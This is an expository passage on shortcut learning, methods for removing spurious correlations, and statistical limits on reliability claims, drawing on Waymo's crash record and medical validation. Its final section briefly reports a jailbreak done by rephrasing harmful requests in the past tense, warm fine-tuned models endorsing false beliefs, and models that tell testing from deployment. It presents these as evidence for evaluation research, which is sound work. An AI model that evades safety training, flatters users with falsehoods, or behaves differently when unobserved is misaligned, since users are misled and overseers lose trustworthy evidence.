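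Retraining only the last layer can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. In *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026), a linear classifier on the fixed features of a small pretrained network had a worst-group accuracy of 72.7% on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining with balanced groups raised this to 90.4%, and average accuracy rose from 88.7% to 92.4%. The features were the same both times, so they must have contained enough information about the birds to support the higher accuracy.

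That network had learned its features from general images, so the result doesn't show what a network learns from biased data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles from images in which mature follicles were usually larger. Retraining its last layer on 372 balanced images raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. The test set was small, so these figures are imprecise, but the network had evidently learned features other than size.

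The smallest group limits how much balanced data is available. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, that group had eight training images, which left 32 images for retraining. The network had usually memorized all 32 already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on examples the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same limited data.

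### Several training environments

Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in a paper of that name, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across environments, such as different hospitals. It needs data from several environments and a record of which environment each example came from.

Suppose that backgrounds match the animals in 95% of photographs from one region and 80% from another, with equal numbers of cows and camels in each. For an animal on grass, a model that sees only the background should give "cow" a probability of 0.95 in the first region and 0.80 in the second, so no single rule is best in both. If the visible features of the animal indicate the right label 95% of the time in both regions, one rule based on them is best everywhere. Let Φ turn an input into features, let w turn features into an answer, and let R_e be the loss in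 environment e. The method then solves:

min over Φ and w of Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

If backgrounds matched the animals 95% of the time in both regions, the background would pass this test too. The method can therefore reject only features whose relation to the label differs between environments.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared several methods on chest X-rays and online comments. The methods could use only one attribute to define groups, which was the patient's race for the X-rays and whether the comment mentioned Black people for the online comments. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy over a larger set of groups, some defined by attributes the methods had no information about.

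| Training method | X-rays: average | X-rays: worst group | Comments: average | Comments: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 48.0% |
| Classifier retrained with balanced labels | 80.9% | 71.1% | 90.4% | 62.8% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced groups | 72.3% | 63.9% | 90.6% | 66.5% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% | 69.6% | 89.5% | 66.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 81.0% | 71.4% | 90.0% | 67.0% |

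Every method raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy. Balancing only the labels, and using groups just to choose settings (second row), achieved nearly all of the gain on X-rays and about three quarters of the best gain on comments. Much of the original problem may therefore have been that one label was rare. Results on the X-rays varied by several points between runs, so the differences among the corrected models there mean little.

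Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which compared methods for data from several environments. None of the methods they tested reliably beat ordinary training under fair model selection. Selection is unfair if researchers choose a method's settings by its accuracy in the new environment, because a developer wouldn't have that information. Delzer and Bender describe the results of such independent comparisons as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialized methods.

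### Without group labels or environments

Some methods replace this information with an assumption about shortcuts. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, assume that spurious features tend to vary most. In the earlier worked example, the max-margin classifier favored the shortcut because the shortcut was three times as large as the intended feature. Whitening removes such advantages by rescaling and decorrelating a network's features so that every direction has the same variance. A linear classifier then learns from the whitened features.

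Holstege and colleagues proved how this works for simulated data like those in Puli and colleagues' noise experiment. When the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, and with their settings for the other quantities, their formulas give the intended feature a weight of about 0.97 and the shortcut an effective weight of about 0.02. Making the shortcut larger doesn't change these weights. The result holds in the limit of a large dataset with more noise features than examples.

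Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MNLI, where the spurious feature was negation. The classifier did use lower-variance features after whitening, so the likely explanation is that negation was not a high-variance feature.

Rammohan and colleagues assume that the intended feature is the main object in a picture. They use a small pretrained network to locate the object, crop the image around it, and classify the crops with a larger network. On Spawrious M2M, a difficult test with misleading backgrounds, this raised the larger network's worst-group accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Cropping can't help when the spurious feature is part of the object, like the color of a tissue stain. It also lowered worst-class accuracy on a set of animal photographs from 75.9% to 70.8%.

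Teney and colleagues train sets of models to differ from one another. This training also needs no group labels, but their best result depended on using labeled images from the new hospital to choose among the models.

Another approach is to alter the training images. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generative model changes each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If a network classifies a face as "smiling" only because a watermark has become darker, the teacher still labels it "not smiling", and the altered image is added to the training set with that label. The training set then includes examples that contradict the shortcut, even if the original data had none.

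The teacher has to supply a lot of information. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. They used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a human expert.

### Comparing the methods on small datasets

Delzer and Bender tested five methods on nine datasets. Eight had 1,000 images each for training and validation, and their rare groups had eight training images and two validation images. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use labeled examples to find the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to it. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results. The middle column weights every group equally.

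| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best overall, but its teacher had learned from data without the spurious correlation. The other methods had labels for the rare groups but no such teacher, so the ranking partly reflects the information each method received. Delzer and Bender have both co-written papers on counterfactual knowledge distillation. On one version of the tissue images, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with this method, and they could not find out why.

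Group DRO may do better in other settings, because here it started from networks that had already learned the shortcut and often memorized the exceptions. In earlier work, group DRO and last-layer retraining succeeded with hundreds of examples from the rare groups.

Choosing settings was a problem for most of the methods. If a model gets each rare image right half the time, and there are two rare groups with two validation images each, it will get all four right by luck one time in 16. A search through 100 settings could therefore produce about six models that look perfect on the rare groups. On the follicle images, Delzer and Bender used the validation score to choose a P-ClArC model with a mean accuracy across groups of 76.6%, when changing one setting would have given 81.1%.

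Delzer and Bender also tested whether an interpretability tool could supply the group labels. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a heat map of the pixels or internal features behind each answer and groups similar maps together. If some answers depend on a watermark and others on the mouth, their heat maps should form separate clusters. The following counts come from the group sizes and accuracies they report for two of the datasets, each with 20 exceptions to the shortcut.

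| Spurious feature | Exceptions found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a plain background | 19 | 2 |
| Darkness of a watermark on a face | 13 | 29 |

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and for neither of the two in which gender was the spurious feature. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers picked out clusters by eye, knowing which feature they were looking for. SpRAy would therefore find less in practice, when the spurious feature isn't known in advance.

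### Automated search in text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava's tool, UNMASK, automates more of the search. It gives a language model unlabeled examples, and the model generates candidate patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any text for the pattern. For MNLI, the model generated 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and statistical tests, repeated on separate data, reduced these to ten.

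To find out which of the ten patterns a classifier uses, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the editing test described earlier. One language model removed each pattern from the texts, and another checked the edits. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits had preserved the correct answer. The researchers counted a pattern as used if removing it made the classifier significantly less confident in the associated label. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six.

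The test may miss some shortcuts. For both classifiers, it did not identify as a shortcut the pattern most strongly associated with contradiction, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Yet removing this pattern lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing ordinary negation words (7.9 points). The pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

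The test raised no false alarms on the 13 patterns that could be tested in movie reviews, where words such as "excellent" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. This is encouraging, but if the tests were independent, a false-alarm rate of up to about 20% could still produce this result.

For online comments, the classifier had to detect toxic language. The dataset labels mentions of eight identities, which can be spurious signs of toxicity. Without seeing these labels, UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight and missed "male" and "female". It also flagged insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect of all ten patterns. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "excellent" is part of what makes a review positive, so a person has to decide whether the classifier should use the words that UNMASK flags.

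Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to define groups for last-layer retraining. BERT's worst-group accuracy on the comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work with hand-labeled groups. Last-layer retraining didn't help on MNLI, where the best method gave less weight to examples that a model using only the shortcuts could answer and raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

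Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a search found the right shortcut. A simple word count produced a list of ten insults and no identity terms. Last-layer retraining with groups based on that list still raised average worst-group accuracy on the comments to 64.8%, though results varied widely between runs.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these methods remove shortcuts that someone has already identified or that show up as differences between groups or environments in the data. Removing one shortcut can leave another in place or even favor it. Suppose the photographs of cows and camels also carry a photographer's mark that matches the animal in 98% of the images in each of the four groups. A model that uses the mark has a worst-group error of 2%, compared with 5% for the model that uses the animal. Group DRO would choose the model that uses the mark, and its high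 worst-group accuracy would make the method appear to have worked.

Gourabathina and colleagues proved more generally that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or group DRO could return a solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The theorem doesn't imply that this harm is common. In their experiments on comments, group DRO with one known identity improved worst-group accuracy measured across all the identities.

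Delzer and Bender found possible shortcuts they had not planned to study. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped some pictures by a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the celebrity photographs, it often grouped faces by background color instead of gender. They had no labels for the bar or the background color, so their accuracy figures can't show whether the corrected networks still relied on either.

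Automated search and broader pretraining data reduce how much a developer has to know beforehand. UNMASK found most of the labeled identities without being given a list of them. On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a large pretrained network and got a worst-group accuracy of 92.8%, with no group labels and no special training. Last-layer retraining had reached 90.4% with a smaller network and group labels.

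But the same large network scored only 52.4% on Spawrious M2M. A CLIP-type model, used without further training, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 82.1% on Spawrious M2M and 46.9% on Waterbirds. A developer who tested either model only on the benchmark where it did well would have missed a serious weakness.

Automated search also misses some shortcuts. UNMASK can't find a shortcut that depends on topic or style if no simple line of code can express it. Its failure to find "male" and "female" was discovered only because people had already labeled those identities in the dataset.

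## What held-out performance can support in a reliability claim

Before a hospital or a car maker relies on a model, it needs a limit on how often the model will fail in the conditions where people will use it, such as fewer than one missed cancer in 10,000 scans at a particular clinic. A high score or a good rank among other models is not enough. A held-out test can support a limit on failures, but the limit becomes much weaker if even a small share of real inputs differ from those in the test.

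### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the conditions of use. The chance that the model passes every trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. For 30,000 trials, that limit is about 1 in 10,000, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all of them less than 5% of the time. Hoeffding's more cautious bound gives a looser limit of about 0.7% for the same result.

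A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. The trials also have to be independent, so thousands of patches cut from a few tissue slides don't count as thousands of trials.

### When some inputs fall outside the test

Now suppose that 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind the test didn't include, such as images from a new scanner, and nobody knows how the model handles them. The cautious assumption is that it fails on all of them. Littlewood and Strigini describe this approach in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a 1993 paper on safety-critical software. When a calculation depends on an assumption that may be false, an engineer can get a conservative estimate by counting every violation as a failure. If q is the share of untested inputs and b is the limit on the failure rate for the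 rest, then:

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − q)·b + q

With b at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1%, the limit is 1.01%, about a hundred times weaker than before.

| Share of inputs unlike the test | Limit after 30,000 trials without failure | Limit after 3,000,000 trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0101% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.1001% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1.0001% |

In the bottom row, a hundred times as many tests of the old kind hardly change the limit. A few tests of the right kind help far more. If testers draw 300 inputs at random from the missing 1% and the model passes them all, the rule of three limits its failure rate there to 1%. The overall limit then falls to 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.02%. (It combines two 95% limits, so the guaranteed confidence drops to 90%.)

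The developer also needs evidence for the value of q. If they log 30,000 real inputs and find none unlike those in the test, the rule of three puts q, the share of such inputs, below 1 in 10,000. But this bound holds only if the developer can recognize an input that differs from the test data. A network can respond to compression traces that people can't see, so someone checking the logs by eye would miss images that differ only in those traces.

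### Total variation distance

We could avoid sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar ones by measuring how much the two distributions differ overall. The total variation distance between the test distribution P and the distribution in use Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

An event here can be anything about an input and its label, including "the model gets this one wrong". The probability of that event can't rise by more than the distance, so:

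failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + TV(P, Q)

The two models that told cows from camels, one by the background and one by the animal, both had 95% accuracy on the test. If the share of animals on their usual background falls from 95% in the test to 85% in use, and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.10, so each model's error rate can be at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The background model's error rate rises to 15%, but the animal model's stays at 5%. The bound is loose for the animal model because the distance doesn't depend on which features a model uses, so the bound must hold even for the model that the shift hurts most.

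With real images, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the source hospital for over 99.9% of X-rays from each of two hospitals. The probability that the network names the first hospital is therefore above 0.999 for X-rays from that hospital and below 0.001 for X-rays from the other, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.998. For a pneumonia detector moved between the two hospitals, the bound would guarantee only that the error rate is at most about 100%, even if the detector worked equally well at both. A developer who fails to tell two sets of images apart hasn't shown that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

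The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy helps predict out-of-distribution accuracy for many shifts. But researchers fitted it to models with error rates of a few percent or more, so it offers little support for a claim about one failure in 10,000.

### The case against testing for very low failure rates

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before deep learning, even without distribution shift. Some aircraft equipment must have a probability of catastrophic failure of about 10⁻⁹ over a flight of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate this. For a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait over a million years, on average, to see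 one failure when running a single copy of the system, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies. Demonstrating this reliability with 95% confidence requires three times as many hours without a failure, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, and extrapolated the trend to the required reliability. In one program, the last bug they would need to find would take about 340,000 years to appear. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years.

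They also rejected a popular remedy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. The reliability calculation for this method assumes that the versions fail independently, and experiments had given reasons to doubt that. Separately trained neural networks can also fail on the same inputs. All 100 BERT models failed on passives, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

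Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, their formula gives the chance that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000, the observer needs to have seen 99,000 failure-free hours. Stronger prior beliefs can improve these odds, but then the claim depends on the evidence for those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even if engineers did build a system this reliable, "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been used a great deal.

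Regulators responded in different ways. The aviation standard of the time asked for good engineering practice and set no numerical target for software errors. British nuclear guidelines told engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant would need separate protection as well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

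Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the outputs are correct. The limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and they denied having set a fixed one such as 10⁻⁴.

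None of this shows that the software is unsafe. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) noted that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe even though nobody could demonstrate the required figures beforehand. But aircraft software has a written specification, which neural networks usually lack, and its engineers can keep safety functions simple and separate.

### Proofs and explanations

Some machine-learning scientists conclude that testing a model only by its inputs and outputs will never be enough for the most dangerous uses. In 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed formal guarantees instead. A developer would supply a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

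Such a proof would cover every input the model of the world allows, including ones no tester thought of. Its weak point is the specification, which may not match what engineers want. Littlewood and Strigini listed that match among the assumptions that can fail, and in 2011 they complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. In image recognition, the gap between what can be specified and what engineers want is wide. A mathematician can prove that small changes to a photograph's pixels won't alter a network's answer, but proving that the network labels a photograph "cow" only when it shows a cow would require a formal definition of how cows look.

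Proofs are more practical for a simple component placed around the model, such as a monitor that stops a robot arm when a person comes within a meter. Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping safety monitors as independent as possible of the main system. If the monitor is independent, the proof holds however the network behaves, provided the monitor's sensors detect the person.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding way to look inside a model. Because a model that relies on a shortcut can score as well as one that doesn't, they want to count findings from interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, as evidence alongside test scores. They require an explanation to make predictions that could prove wrong and to hold up on new kinds of input, a condition that many current tools don't meet.

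In one of their examples, every doctor in some training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that text can show which. An explanation checked only on in-distribution data is therefore underspecified in the same way as the model. In an experiment they cite, researchers studied chat conversations and found an internal feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

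### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case for the opposing view, that restricted conditions and a long record of use can justify relying on a model nobody fully understands. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same areas.

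The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, even though 3 is a small number. A fleet with an expected 8 such crashes would have 3 or fewer less than 5% of the time, and even 8 would be 86% below the human figure.

These are a company's figures about its own product, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, ranging by city from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge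 from written reports which crashes a person would have reported. Some of those judgments may be wrong, but it is hard to attribute the overall 68% gap to such errors.

Neither comparison covers every condition or outcome. Waymo leaves freeways out of its figures because it has driven too few miles on them, and its cities get little or no snow. It also says it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would only support a claim that the fatal crash rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate of deaths for US drivers.

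Rare conditions can also disappear into a good average. If one mile in 100,000 runs through a flooded street, the whole record contains about 2,700 such miles, and the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the total. The US road-safety regulator's recall notices suggest that this is a real concern:

- In December 2025, Waymo notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after incidents involving school buses in Austin. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026.
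- In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026).
- In June 2026, it recalled vehicles over their behavior around construction zones. The NHTSA report on that recall says that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to resume it on June 25.
- In November 2026, it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier.

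The crash figures still hold after the recalls, because the cars did avoid those injuries on ordinary streets. The recalls show how Waymo handles inputs its tests missed. When it found the problem with flooding, it tightened the weather limits on its service before it had a permanent fix. In the earlier formula, this reduces q, the share of inputs outside the tested conditions. Waymo can do this because it knows each car's location and the weather there, and can keep cars in the depot.

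Waymo's record also pools miles from all its software versions, while the rule of three applies to a single, unchanging version. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a late fix to complex software can be as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Waymo therefore checks each new version separately before release, and says it uses crash statistics to confirm those checks afterwards, not to decide whether a version is safe enough. Some of its evidence resembles a stress test. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from one Arizona city, its system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

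### Trials at new hospitals

Medical developers can rarely collect the equivalent of 271 million miles before a product is in use, so they depend more on external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from places that supplied no training data. In 2021, the medical-device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for machine learning. These include keeping test data independent of training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring models after release. The last two address distribution shift.

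External validation is much better evidence than another test at the training hospital, but the number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. If a model works at all ten of ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, at 95% confidence (the exact form of the rule of three). To bring that limit below 5%, the model would have to work at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals. Real studies use whichever hospitals agree to take part, and these may share the practices that make a shortcut work, such as X-raying the sickest patients in bed. A stress test that edits out the suspected cue can reveal such a shortcut at a single hospital, though it can't measure how often the model will fail.

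### General-purpose models

A language model that answers any question has no defined operating limits comparable to a mapped area or a restriction on weather conditions. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests before deployment often fail to predict how such models behave in actual use. They also write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behaviors, though mature safety-critical industries often have to give assurances of this kind.

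Benchmarks are part of the problem because they may contain artifacts or leaked answers, or test the wrong task. But even with better benchmarks, nobody could list beforehand all the inputs a model will receive in deployment. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study, models fine-tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing false beliefs 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

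They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Without a rate, this is weak evidence of unreliability, because even a model that fails once in 10,000 interactions would fail about 30 times in 300,000. The example does show that real use can supply large samples. If reviewers checked 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no serious errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the rate of serious errors for the people using the model at that time, provided the reviewers could recognize every such error.

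That record would not show how often the model fails when someone is trying to make it fail. A failure rate applies only while inputs arrive with stable probabilities, and an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can use it every time and share it. The record would also have to start again with each new version of the model, as the experiment with warmer models suggests.

Test results are also weaker evidence when a model can distinguish testing from deployment, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. If a model can do this reliably, the total variation distance between test and deployment inputs must be close to 1, so good behavior in tests puts almost no limit on bad behavior in deployment. Such a model won't necessarily behave worse when it isn't being tested, but a developer can't rule that out by running more tests that the model recognizes.

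Formal guarantees are even harder to get here than in image recognition, because the specification would have to define which answers are harmful in every conversation, and the model of the world would have to include what people do with those answers. For now, developers mostly rely on several layers of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a filter that checks its answers. If each of these two layers misses one attack in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If the same unusual phrasing defeats both, they can both miss as many as one in 100, and Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies again.

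A company can support a reliability claim more easily if it uses a general-purpose model for one narrow job. For example, if the model only copies dates and amounts from the company's invoices, testers can draw a random sample of real invoices, and the software can send any unfamiliar layout to a person. The rule of three then supports a claim about those invoices, as long as suppliers keep sending the same kinds of invoices and the company keeps the same model.
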